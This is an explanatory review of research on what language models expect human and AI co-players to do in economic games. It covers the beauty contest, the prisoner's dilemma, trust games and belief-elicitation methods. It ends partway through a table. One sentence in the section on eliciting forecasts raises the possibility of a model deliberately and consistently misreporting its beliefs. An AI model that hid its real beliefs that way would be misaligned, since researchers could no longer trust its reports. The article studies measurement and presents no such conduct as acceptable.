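# What language models predict human and AI co-players will do in games

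## The games, and what a player has to predict

Game theory studies situations in which the best choice for one party depends on what other parties choose. For decades, economists have studied how people reason about one another by having them play small games with fixed rules and cash prizes. Researchers now use the same games with large language models, the systems that generate text in products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model reads the rules in a prompt and replies with a move. The prompt can also say who the other players are, and changing a few words of that description can change the model's move substantially. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) asked OpenAI's model o1 to guess a number close to two-thirds of the average guess. Its guesses averaged about 20 when the other players were described as "humans" and were always 0 when they were described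 as "other AI models".

Both prompts gave the same rules and the same aim of winning. If o1 was trying to win, the natural explanation for the gap is that it expected fairly high guesses from humans and zeros from AIs.

Economists call such a forecast a belief. Applied to a language model, the word means an expectation that researchers can elicit by asking the model, infer from its choices, or decode from its internal activity. It does not imply that the model has experiences.

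### Belief, preference and best response

A co-player is the other participant in a game, whether partner or opponent. A player's belief is the probability it assigns to each action the co-player might take. Its preference is how it values the possible outcomes, which can include what the co-player receives. For example, a player may prefer equal shares or care only about its own money.

Belief and preference together give every action an expected value:

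$$EU(a) = \sum_{b} \mu(b)\,u(a,b)$$

Here $a$ is an action open to the player, $b$ is an action the co-player might take, $\mu(b)$ is the probability the player assigns to $b$, and $u(a,b)$ is how much the player values the outcome of $a$ and $b$ together. For each available action, the player multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The action with the highest total is the best response.

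When both players move at once, each has to choose based on what it expects the other to do. A best response is the best choice given that expectation, so a player can make it and still lose if the expectation is wrong.

In a Nash equilibrium, every player has correct beliefs about the others and plays a best response to them, so nobody would gain by changing their own move alone. A player who makes the equilibrium move when co-players do not may therefore be making a mistake. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, use this point to criticize earlier studies that took equilibrium play by a language model as a sign of strategic thinking. For them, strategic thinking requires a belief about the co-player, an evaluation of the available actions based on that belief, and a choice that follows from both.

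### The beauty contest and level-k reasoning

The game o1 played is the beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100 without seeing the others' picks, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, often two-thirds, wins. A player therefore has to predict only the average guess. The name goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 described newspaper competitions in which readers had to pick the face closest to the average taste of all the competitors.

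The only Nash equilibrium of the two-thirds game is for everyone to guess 0. The average cannot exceed 100, so the winning number cannot exceed 66.7, and there is no reason to guess higher. If everyone sees this, the winning number cannot exceed 44.4, and repeating the step lowers the limit toward 0. But the argument works only if every player follows it and trusts that all the others do too.

People mostly do neither. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the two-thirds version with 67 people in groups of 15 to 18, for a prize of about $13 a round. The average guess in the first round was 36.73, and nobody chose 0. The best guess would have been about 25, so a player who worked out the equilibrium and chose 0 would have lost.

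Nagel explained the guesses by how many steps of reasoning people take from a starting point of 50. Later work calls this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player picks at random without thinking about the others, so their guess averages 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and best-responds, a level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. A level-$k$ player guesses $50 \times (2/3)^k$.

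| Level | Average the player expects | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no forecast | 50 on average |
| 1 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 |

The guesses shrink towards 0 but never reach it. They first round to 0 after twelve steps, so a player who answers 0 has presumably worked out the limit directly instead of going through each step. Almost half of the first-round guesses in Nagel's two-thirds sessions were close to level 1 or level 2, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond.

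A player's level reflects its beliefs about the other players as well as its own reasoning ability. Someone might guess 22 because they cannot manage a third step of reasoning, or because they expect the others to stop after one. The first explanation looks weak for o1, which guessed near 20 against humans but went straight to 0 when the prompt said that the others were AIs, so it was able to find the equilibrium.

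Level-k reasoning is also rather rigid, because each player assumes that all the others are exactly one level below. Cognitive hierarchy theory, a close relative, lets a player expect a mixture of all the lower levels. For example, a player who thinks that two-fifths of the others are at level 0 and three-fifths at level 1 expects an average of $0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 33.3 = 40$ and guesses 26.7, which is not in the table.

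For this reason, working out the average a player expected is often more useful than assigning the guess a level. The best guess is two-thirds of the expected average, so dividing the guess by two-thirds gives that average. A guess of 20 implies an expected average of 30, and a guess of 0 implies that the player expects everyone to guess 0.

The conversion assumes that the player wants to win and can do the arithmetic. It recovers only the average guess the player expects, so a player who expects everyone to guess 30 looks the same as one who expects half the group to guess 10 and the other half 50. It also assumes a large group, because a player's own guess counts toward the average. The correction is small for 15 players, where someone who expects the others to average 50 should guess 32.6 instead of 33.3.

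With two players, the lower guess wins, because two-thirds of the average of two numbers is always nearer to the lower one. As Nagel notes, a guess of 0 is therefore at least as good as any other, whatever the co-player does. Kim's prompts mention "all participants" without giving their number, so a model that pictured a single AI opponent could answer 0 without predicting what that opponent would do. The usual reading assumes that the model pictured many players.

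### Cooperation, trust and division

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gave 25 language models a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets none. Each player has to predict whether the other will cooperate.

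For a purely selfish player in a single round, that prediction doesn't affect the best choice. Let $q$ be the probability that the co-player cooperates. Cooperating earns $3q$ points on average, and defecting earns $5q + 1(1-q)$, or $1 + 4q$. Defecting is ahead by $1 + q$, so it is better for any $q$. A selfish player therefore defects whether it expects cooperation or defection, and an observer who sees only the defection can't tell which it expected. In the beauty contest, by contrast, even a purely selfish player has to forecast the average to choose well, at least in a large group.

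Yet people cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-shot experiments, according to meta-analyses cited by Affonso. The forecast can matter once a player cares about something other than its own points. Suppose a player dislikes taking advantage of a cooperator so much that the 5 points are worth only 2 to it. Cooperating is still worth $3q$, but defecting is now worth $2q + 1(1-q) = 1 + q$, so cooperating is better when $q$ is above one half. This player defects if it expects a 37 per cent chance of cooperation, as in the human experiments, and cooperates if it expects 60 per cent. Economists use the term conditional cooperation for players who cooperate if, and only if, they expect the co-player to do so.

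Replacing "human" with "AI" in a prompt could therefore change such a player's move purely by changing its belief. But the new label could also change how much the player minds exploiting the co-player, and the rate of cooperation alone does not separate these two effects.

Affonso's models played ten rounds and could see the history, so even a selfish player had some reason to predict whether defecting now would make the co-player less likely to cooperate later.

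The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Each player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. If there are four players and the pot doubles, a player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar it contributes, so a selfish player in a single round keeps everything, whatever it expects the others to do. A conditional cooperator needs to predict how much the others will give. In the human experiments that Affonso cites, people contributed 37.7 per cent of their money on average.

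In the trust game, the first mover decides how much money to pass to the second mover, the experimenter triples that amount, and the second mover decides how much to send back. Even a selfish first mover has to predict what share will come back, because passing money makes a profit if the second mover returns more than a third of the tripled amount and a loss if the second mover returns less. The second mover has nothing to predict, having already seen the first mover's choice. In a single round, a selfish second mover returns nothing, so a selfish first mover who expects this passes nothing.

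People return close to one third of the tripled sum, the share at which the first mover breaks even. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* summarises the original 1995 experiment, in which each player started with $10. Of the 32 first movers, 30 passed something. The average amount passed was $5.16, and first movers ended about 50 cents worse off than if they had kept their money, a return of roughly 30 per cent of the tripled sum. Affonso gives a later human baseline of about 37 per cent, which would have left them slightly ahead. A selfish first mover should pass nothing if sure of a 30 per cent return and everything if sure of 37 per cent, so a small error in the forecast can reverse the best response.

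The last of the five games is the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The responder sees the offer before deciding, so only the proposer has to predict what the other player will do, by judging how likely the responder is to accept each possible offer.

Suppose a proposer with $100 cares only about money and expects the responder to accept $30 with probability 0.6, $40 with probability 0.9, and $50 for certain. Offering $30 then earns the proposer $70 \times 0.6 = 42$ dollars on average, offering $40 earns 54 dollars, and offering $50 earns 50 dollars, so the best response among these offers is $40. If the proposer expected the responder to take any positive amount, it would offer as little as the rules allow. Humans offer 40 per cent on average across the 37 studies behind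 Affonso's baseline. A generous offer is ambiguous because it can come from fear of rejection or from a liking for fairness.

For language models, this leaves three questions. The first is what they expect humans, other AIs and copies of themselves to do. The second is whether those co-players behave as the models expect. The third is whether a model makes the best response to what it expects, since it could forecast human guesses very well and still answer 0 because that is the textbook solution.

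## How a model's expectations are separated from its preferences

Take the prisoner's dilemma again, with 3 points each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 against 0 if only one defects. Suppose a player loses β for each point by which it finishes ahead, so that beating a cooperator 5–0 is worth only 5 − 5β to it. If it believes that the co-player will cooperate with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $3p$ and defecting is worth $(5-5\beta)p + (1-p)$. It therefore cooperates when

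$$p \ge \frac{1}{5\beta - 1}$$

With β = 0.6, the player cooperates if it thinks the co-player is at least 50% likely to cooperate. With β = 0.45, the threshold rises to 80%, and below β = 0.4 the player defects even if it is certain the co-player will cooperate.

Now suppose that a model cooperates when the prompt calls the co-player an AI and defects when the prompt calls it a human. Two quite different models would do this:

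| Model | Co-player | β | Cooperates if $p$ is at least | Its belief $p$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | cooperate |
| A | human | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | defect |
| B | AI | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | cooperate |
| B | human | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.6 | defect |

Two models can both defect against humans and cooperate with AIs for different reasons. Model A expects less cooperation from humans than from AIs, while model B expects the same from both but has a weaker preference against beating a human. Repeating the game would not reveal this difference, but it matters for predicting what the models will do next. If both were told that humans cooperate 60 per cent of the time, model A would start cooperating with them and model B would keep defecting.

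To tell the two apart, a researcher has to measure the belief separately from the choice, or else control it.

### Asking for a forecast

The simplest method is to ask the model for the probability that the co-player will cooperate, giving it the same rules and co-player label as when it plays. Answers of 0.7 for AIs and 0.4 for humans would point to model A, and 0.6 for both would point to model B.

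It is less obvious when to ask the model what it expects its co-player to do. If the model forecasts before it moves, it can read its forecast while choosing and may pick a move that fits it. If it forecasts after it moves, it can see its move and may give a forecast that justifies it, such as saying that it expected defection after it has defected.

Asking in a separate conversation avoids both problems. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) give a model the same information in two fresh contexts, asking for a probability in one and a decision in the other. They point out that in experiments with people, stating a belief can affect the choice that follows. Unlike a person, a model can make the choice with no memory of having stated a belief.

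The prompt that asks for a model's belief and the prompt that asks for its move must describe the same co-player. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), which scores models at every decision in games with hidden information, asks for the belief after the move, in a call that doesn't include the move. But its belief prompt tells the model to assume an opponent that can't be exploited, while its action prompt doesn't describe the opponent. If the belief and the move don't match, the model may have assumed a different opponent in each call. This would be a serious flaw in a study of co-player labels, where the description of the co-player is what is being tested.

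Asking the question may also make the model think about the co-player in a way it otherwise wouldn't. There is little evidence on this, but *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) found that adding belief reports did not reliably improve a model's inferences about its opponent. Giving the model correct beliefs did improve its choices.

Even a forecast cleanly separated from preferences could be a plausible number with no connection to the model's decisions. Yamin and colleagues devised two checks for this and applied them to medical diagnosis, where the unknown is a patient's condition instead of a co-player's move. The first check is whether the reported probability includes all the information about the patient's condition that the model uses in its decision. If it does, then among patients to whom the model gives a 30 per cent chance of illness, those it diagnoses as ill should be ill no more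 often than the rest. If they are ill more often, the diagnoses drew on information missing from the reported probability. The second check is whether the model becomes more likely to diagnose illness as its reported probability rises.

All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed the first check. Adding the model's decision to its report reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5 or 6 per cent on average for DeepSeek R1 and two settings of GPT-5, and by 15 per cent for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. On the second check, 15 of the 16 combinations were at least consistent with decisions that follow the reports. The stated forecasts of strong models therefore look incomplete but usable, at least in medicine. The same checks would work in a game if the researcher also recorded what the co-players did next, but they would not detect a model that deliberately and consistently misreported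 its beliefs.

### Scoring rules and promised rewards

Economists often pay people for accurate forecasts, using a formula that makes honesty the most profitable policy. The best-known is the quadratic scoring rule. With a top prize of $10, it pays

$$10 \times \left(1 - (r - x)^2\right)$$

dollars, where $r$ is the reported probability of cooperation and $x$ is 1 if the co-player cooperates and 0 if not. Here is what various reports would earn someone who really believes that the probability is 0.7:

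| Report | Paid if the co-player cooperates | Paid if it defects | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| 0.6 | $8.40 | $6.40 | $7.80 |
| 0.7 | $9.10 | $5.10 | $7.90 |
| 0.9 | $9.90 | $1.90 | $7.50 |
| 1.0 | $10.00 | $0.00 | $7.00 |

With the squared penalty, the honest report earns the most. If the penalty were the plain distance between report and outcome, an honest report of 0.7 would earn $5.80 on average and a report of 1 would earn $7.00, so the forecaster would have a reason to exaggerate.

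The quadratic rule has weaknesses even with people. Misstating a forecast by 0.1 costs only 10 cents, so the incentive to report honestly is weak. People who dislike risk may also report forecasts closer to 0.5, which pays $7.50 whatever happens.

Language models pose a more basic problem, since nobody pays them and they have nothing to spend money on. Yamin and colleagues consider it difficult to give a model a credible incentive, and they avoid assuming that it wants any particular reward. They did test telling the models in the prompt that squared error would determine the score. This changed the forecasts of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 about as much as asking the same question again, but it changed Llama 4 Scout's considerably more.

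The null result is hard to interpret because GPT-5 may already have been giving its best estimate, or it may have ignored the announcement. Llama's shift also does not show which of its two answers was closer to whatever guides its decisions. Announcing the unsquared penalty is a clearer test, because a model that is trying to maximise its score should then move its answer from 0.7 to 1.

A promised reward probably works on a model mainly as an instruction. Mentioning squared error makes clear that the researcher wants a careful probability rather than a yes-or-no guess, and a model can comply without wanting anything. Points in the games work the same way. OpenAI's o1 received no prize in Kim's beauty contest, and its guesses make sense as attempts to follow the prompt's instruction to win. So scoring rules are no more suspect than the games themselves, but a researcher who doubts a model's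 forecasts can't expect to fix them by raising the promised reward from $10 to $1,000.

### Inferring the belief from a choice

Another approach is to skip the question and use a game in which preferences have little effect on the choice. The standard example is the beauty contest, where the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins, so a player who wants to win and guesses 20 must expect an average of about 30.

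Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli also use the 11–20 money request game. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels. Someone who expects the co-player to ask for 20 should therefore ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on.

A player's request gives only limited information about what they expect the co-player to do. A request for 17 is worth 17 plus 20 times the probability that the co-player asks for 18. A player trying to earn the most money would therefore choose 17 over a safe request for 20 only if they thought that probability was at least 15 per cent. A request for 19 requires only a 5 per cent chance that the co-player asks for 20. A request for 20 is ambiguous, because it is the best response to a co-player who asks for 11 and also the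 obvious choice for someone who hasn't thought about the co-player at all.

These inferences also depend on the model being able to work out its best response. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli checked this by telling models how deeply their opponents reasoned, which fixes the correct answer in advance. In the beauty contest, many of the misses came from poor arithmetic, and accepting answers within 10 per cent of the target instead of 5 per cent often improved the scores meaningfully. In an ordinary experiment, where nobody knows the model's belief in advance, an arithmetic error looks like a different belief. A model that expects an average of 22.2 should guess 14.8. If it miscalculates and answers 16, the researcher will conclude that it expected 24.

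A researcher who infers a model's belief by assuming that it best-responds also cannot use that belief to test whether it does, because the test would be circular. The test requires a measure of belief from another source.

### When ratings and bets disagree

Asking and inferring can give opposite answers. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, compared the two methods for a choice between relying on a person and a machine. They first asked eight models from mid-2024 to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending music. Every model rated the human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

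Bo and colleagues then showed the same models ten past predictions by an expert and by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on which would get the next case right. One predictor was 90 per cent accurate and the other 50 per cent. The expert was more accurate in half of the trials and the algorithm in the other half, so a model that followed the record would have bet on each equally often. The models favoured the algorithm, choosing it 69.9 per cent of the time when the task was to predict students' performance. In 35 of the 48 combinations of model and task, they were significantly more likely to bet on the better predictor when it was the algorithm. When Bo and colleagues called both predictors algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference, so the labels "human" and "algorithm" were probably responsible.

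The ratings and bets aren't directly comparable, because the rating question came with no track record and the bet came with ten results. A model could trust cardiologists in general and still sensibly bet against one who had done badly. This difference in information doesn't justify betting on the worse predictor, though. The ratings are also hard to interpret as beliefs, because a trust score mixes expectations with preferences. A model might rate a journalist above an algorithm because it expects better articles or because it prefers that people write the news.

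Bo and colleagues repeated both studies in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average ratings of humans and algorithms were close to equal, but all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict. The bets were much more accurate and showed only borderline signs of favouring algorithms. The ratings therefore favoured algorithms more than the bets did, the reverse of 2024.

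In the 2024 ratings, the models also trusted the machine less when it was called an "LLM agent" and more when it was called an expert algorithm. Experiments that describe an AI co-player in different words may therefore be measuring different expectations.

### Comparing a transfer with a gift

In the trust game, a first mover may pass money because it expects some back or because it likes giving. Researchers can separate these motives by running a second version in which the experimenter still triples the money but the recipient cannot return any. Giving in this version can't depend on an expected return, so the extra amount the player passes in the trust game is a rough measure of how much it expects back.

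Suppose a model passes $6 to AIs and $4 to humans in the trust game. If it gives AIs $3 and humans $1 when the recipient can't return any money, it passes $3 more to each in the trust game, and it appears to be more generous to AIs without expecting more from them. If it instead gives $1 to each when the recipient can't return any money, it passes $5 more to AIs and $3 more to humans in the trust game, which suggests that it expects AIs to return more.

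Subtracting the gift from the amount passed in the trust game gives a sum of money, which doesn't show what share the player expects back. A selfish player with $10 gives nothing in the gift version and passes everything in the trust game whenever it expects more than a third of the tripled sum to come back. The difference is therefore $10 whether it expects 40 per cent or 60 per cent. Researchers can instead ask for the expected share. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) does this by repeatedly turning a model's forecasts into new example data until the forecasts settle. Comparing the two games also assumes that a model is equally generous in both.

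### Disclosing the co-player's rule

A researcher can also tell the model what the co-player will do. If models A and B are both told that their co-player will cooperate with probability 0.6, whether it is labelled human or AI, model A cooperates with humans and AIs, while model B cooperates only with AIs. With the belief fixed, any remaining difference in how a model treats the two labels comes from its preferences, provided that the model accepts what it is told and can work out the consequences.

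The most elaborate use of this idea is by Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. A language model plays one to five rounds with a scripted partner whose rule appears in the prompt. The partner might always choose the same number, for example, or copy the model's previous move. In each round both players receive 10 tokens and choose a number from 0 to 10. What the number means depends on the game:

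- In the public goods game it is the player's contribution.
- In the collective-risk dilemma it is a contribution towards a threshold, and if the two fall short they may both lose part of what they kept.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma it is the effort put into harvesting a shared stock, which collapses if they take too much.

The choices also help or harm an environmental outcome that never affects anyone's earnings. Abels and colleagues assume that the model values the result, up to a scaling constant, as

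$$U = \theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\right] - \theta_{eq}\,|X-Y| + \theta_{env}E$$

where $X$ is the model's own earnings, $Y$ is the partner's and $E$ is the environmental outcome. The weight $\theta_m$ measures how much money matters, and $\theta_a$ is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's money. The term $\theta_{eq}$ penalises any gap in earnings, whereas β in the earlier example penalises only finishing ahead.

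Models also make mistakes that can look like preferences. A player who contributes little may be selfish, or may not have thought about later rounds. Abels and colleagues therefore add five parameters for imperfect decisions: inconsistency in picking the better action, discounting of the future, planning only one round ahead, a habit of repeating the last move, and random lapses. They estimate these together with the preferences, so a low contribution can count partly as evidence of selfishness and partly of short-sightedness.

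Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B were tested in 500 scenarios per game. They also took 15 simpler tests of preference, such as dividing money with a passive recipient, in which all three gave the recipient's money roughly as much weight as their own. In the games, $\theta_a$ was close to zero for every model, and the weight on the environment was also lower than in the simpler tests. The gap remained in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for. All three models earned more in the games than expected from their answers in the simpler tests.

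Because the partner's rule was in the prompt, a wrong forecast is unlikely to explain this gap. The gap therefore casts doubt on the shortcut of measuring a model's generosity in a division task, assuming that it carries over to a game, and attributing any behavior it doesn't explain to belief. Comparing a trust-game transfer with a gift relies on a weaker version of the same assumption.

To test whether their method could detect known preferences, Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 personas with different priorities. In the games, personas that cared only about their own money averaged an estimated $\theta_a$ of 0.05, and those that cared only about the partner's money averaged 0.93. The method mostly missed finer distinctions, with personas meant to put a weight of one-third or one-half on money coming out at 0.47 and 0.48. Still, the joint estimates predicted unseen choices better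 than calculations that assumed perfect decisions or took the persona's intended preferences as given. Estimates from one game also helped predict play in the others.

None of this shows what a model expects when nobody discloses the rule. Abels and colleagues warn that with unknown partners, inaccurate expectations could distort the estimated preferences. For example, Model A defects against humans because it expects only a 0.4 chance of cooperation. A researcher who assumed that it expected 0.7 would conclude that its β towards humans was below 0.49, when it is actually 0.6. Even when the rules are disclosed, more than one split between preferences and mistakes can fit the data.

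### Reading reasoning traces

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search it for what the models expect other players to do. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli ask models to write out each step of their reasoning against human opponents, then categorise that reasoning. It can show details that are missing from the choice alone, such as whether a model that guesses 20 in the beauty contest expects everyone to guess similar numbers or expects a wide spread.

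A model's written reasoning may also mention several expectations without settling on one, so the researcher has to decide which to treat as the model's prediction. The reasoning also may not have produced the answer. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b as it moved around a grid with no co-player. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then chose that direction anyway.

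Reasoning can also change what the researcher is trying to measure. The same study estimated the model's preferences from its internal state before and after the model reasoned. The earlier estimates predicted 29.2 per cent of its actions in new cases, and the later ones predicted 45.2 per cent. A belief measured without reasoning may likewise poorly predict a choice the model makes after it reasons at length.

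*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a model's apparent view of its opponent through the reasoning trace. When the opponent moved at random, the model identified its type correctly only 26 per cent of the time but had an 87 per cent chance of playing the optimal action, because constant defection is a safe choice when the model is unsure. Playing the optimal action is therefore poor evidence that the model predicted its opponent correctly.

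### Decoding internal activations

The last method examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing an answer. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, run a model through many games against opponents whose strategies the researchers know. Just before the model moves, they record activations from its middle layers. They train a linear probe, a simple statistical model that takes a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict the opponent's strategy. They then apply the probe to new games and treat its output as the model's internal belief. In four of five comparisons, these decoded beliefs were more accurate than the models' stated beliefs.

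The probe is trained on the true answer, so it uses whatever in the model's activations best predicts that answer. It may therefore fail to reveal the model's mistaken expectations. If a model wrongly expects humans to cooperate 70 per cent of the time, for example, a probe trained on what humans actually do might pick up accurate information elsewhere in the activations instead.

The probe might also be doing the inference itself. To check, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw game history. It did much worse than the probe at identifying the opponent's type or the Nash equilibrium, which suggests that the models had computed some information about both. But it did almost as well as the probe at predicting the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves. The evidence that the models did their own inference is therefore weakest for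 the quantity most like a forecast of what the co-player will do next.

Decoding also requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can't use it on closed models such as GPT-5. Even when information is present in the activations, it may not affect the move. Researchers can test this by altering the activations towards a different belief and checking whether the move changes. When Sobotka and colleagues tried this, it affected the models' actions only weakly.

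## Do models expect humans to reason less deeply than AIs?

Dividing a player's guess in the two-thirds beauty contest by two-thirds gives the average the player expected. If a model's guess changes when only the co-player label changes, the model probably expects one kind of co-player to reason further than the other. Kim tested this on 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the newest released in autumn 2025. Each model played the game 50 times against each of three co-player labels, "humans", "other AI models" and "AI models like you", for a total of 4,200 guesses.

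The median guess among the 21 models that Kim counts as distinguishing between the labels was 20 against humans and 0 against AIs. These models typically expected humans to average about 30, a little more than one step of reasoning down from 50, and expected AIs to play the equilibrium.

Kim sorts the 28 models into three groups. The table gives median guesses for three models from each.

| Group | Model | "humans" | "other AI models" | "AI models like you" |
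|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops to 0 | o3 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Drops to 0 | GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Drops to 0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Drops part of the way | GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Drops part of the way | Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 |
| Drops part of the way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| No difference or an irregular one | Claude 3 Haiku | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| No difference or an irregular one | GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |
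| No difference or an irregular one | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 10 | 10.5 |

Twelve models dropped to 0, nine dropped part of the way, and seven showed no difference or an irregular one. The first two groups largely agree about humans. Their median guesses against humans were all between 12.5 and 22, and six models gave exactly 22, the level-2 answer. They disagree much more about AIs. GPT-4o's guess of 15 implies it expected other AIs to average 22.5, while o3 expected them to average 0.

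21 is probably an undercount of the models that expect AIs to guess lower than humans. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite also guessed significantly lower against other AIs than against humans, but Kim classes them as anomalous because their guesses went up again when the prompt said "like you". Including them brings the count to 23 of the 28 models.

### Is this self-awareness?

Kim interprets the results as a sign of self-awareness, defined as the capacity to reason differently depending on the type of opponent, and makes no claim about consciousness. Kim also concludes that the self-aware models rank themselves as the most rational, other AIs second and humans last. The economist Tyler Cowen shared the paper on his blog, Marginal Revolution, and found the results interesting but disagreed with the term "self-aware". He didn't explain why, but there are several reasons to object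 to the term.

A player can guess 0 against AIs simply because it believes that AIs guess about 0, without knowing that it is an AI itself. People who hold the same belief make the same adjustment. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) tested 72 university students in a three-player version of the two-thirds game with a £3 prize. The students played against two other students and then against ChatGPT and Claude. They guessed 29 on average against students and 23 against the chatbots, mainly because more of them chose 0. Half of the students lowered their guess, by 18 points on average.

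The students who chose 0 against the chatbots cited the chatbots' reasoning ability and, to the surprise of Barak and Costa-Gomes, their tendency to cooperate. If everyone picks 0, everyone ties and shares the prize, so a player might choose 0 because it expects the others to cooperate on that outcome. A language model that guesses 0 against AIs could therefore expect them to be rational or cooperative, and we can't tell which from the guess alone.

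People do not always adjust to AI opponents either. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides a limited force among several battlefields. The human participants hardly changed their strategies when the tournament included language models. An adjustment in one game may therefore not carry over to others, and Kim acknowledges that the self-awareness measure uses a single task.

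Kim also argues that self-awareness emerges as models advance, because the models that ignored the labels were mostly older or smaller. But a model's expectations can affect its guess only if it can reason about its opponents. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a median guess of 50 under all three labels, which would be a best response only if it expected an average of 75. It seems not to have taken even the first step of that reasoning, so its guesses don't show what it expected of humans or AIs. Lee and Kader (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, likewise found virtually no strategic reasoning in standard models until the first models trained to reason at length appeared.

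Similarly, the shift that Barak and Costa-Gomes found in people came mainly from students who had shown high strategic ability in other tasks. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) also cites an experiment by Fehr and Huck in which players below a certain level of cognitive ability did not adapt to their opponents at all. Better strategic reasoning would therefore produce the pattern that Kim attributes to self-awareness.

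### What "like you" adds

Only the third label refers to the model itself, so the guesses made under it are the best evidence for Kim's ranking. Across the 21 models, the median guess was on average 1.15 points lower against "AI models like you" than against "other AI models". Kim reports that eight models had a lower median, although the medians printed in the paper show nine. The other twelve had a median of 0, the lowest possible guess, under both labels.

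Their average guesses still differed slightly between the two cases. GPT-4.1 averaged 5.10 against other AIs and 0.86 against AIs like itself, so it chose 0 more consistently against the latter. Of the 21 models, 20 had a lower average against AIs like themselves. The exception was o1, which always guessed 0 in both cases.

A drop of 1.15 points looks negligible next to the average drop of 15.6 between humans and other AIs, but points are a poor measure of depth near the floor. Moving from level 1 to level 2 lowers a guess by 11 points, while everything beyond level 8 fits into the last 2 points. The number of steps that a guess $g$ represents is

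$$k = \frac{\ln(50/g)}{\ln(1.5)}$$

By this measure, Claude Opus 4 took 2.4 steps against humans, 4.4 against other AIs and 6.7 against AIs like itself. The gap between humans and other AIs is slightly smaller in steps than the gap between other AIs and AIs like itself, although it is more than twice as large in points. The second gap is only half a step for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and less than a tenth of a step for Claude Opus 4.1.

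The lower guesses still don't show that the models consider themselves cleverer than other AIs, because a model can also get to 0 by assuming that its co-players reason exactly as it does. In that case they will all choose the same number, and 0 is the only number equal to two-thirds of itself.

Kim counters that the ordering was consistent across 21 diverse models and that "like you" had an effect beyond the word "AI", which suggests that the models have some representation of themselves. The effect of "like you" does suggest that the phrase matters. The consistency is weaker evidence, because Kim had already set aside the two Gemini 2.0 models that distinguished humans from AIs but reversed the last part of the ordering.

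The comparison with humans has a different problem, because anyone who plays well will seem to think they are a step ahead of the group. To win, they have to guess below the average they expect. Predicting that humans will average 30 also doesn't imply a low opinion of them, because that average would take slightly more reasoning than Nagel's students showed.

Kim used one prompt for each label and warns that details of the wording could affect the results, such as the phrase "like you" and an instruction to take a deep breath and think step by step. The paper's results section also refers to "advanced AI models", although the printed prompts don't contain the word "advanced". If the models saw that word, they had already been told that these opponents were capable.

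### Experts, other models and copies

A label that suggests skill without mentioning AI may have the same effect, and Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tested one in their own version of the two-thirds game. They told eight models that the ten other participants were humans, LLMs, experts or copies of the model itself, or just called them opponents. The table shows the level each model played most often, with ∞ for a model that went straight to the equilibrium.

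| Model | Opponent | Human | LLM | Expert | Itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | 2 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| o3-mini | ∞ | 2 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
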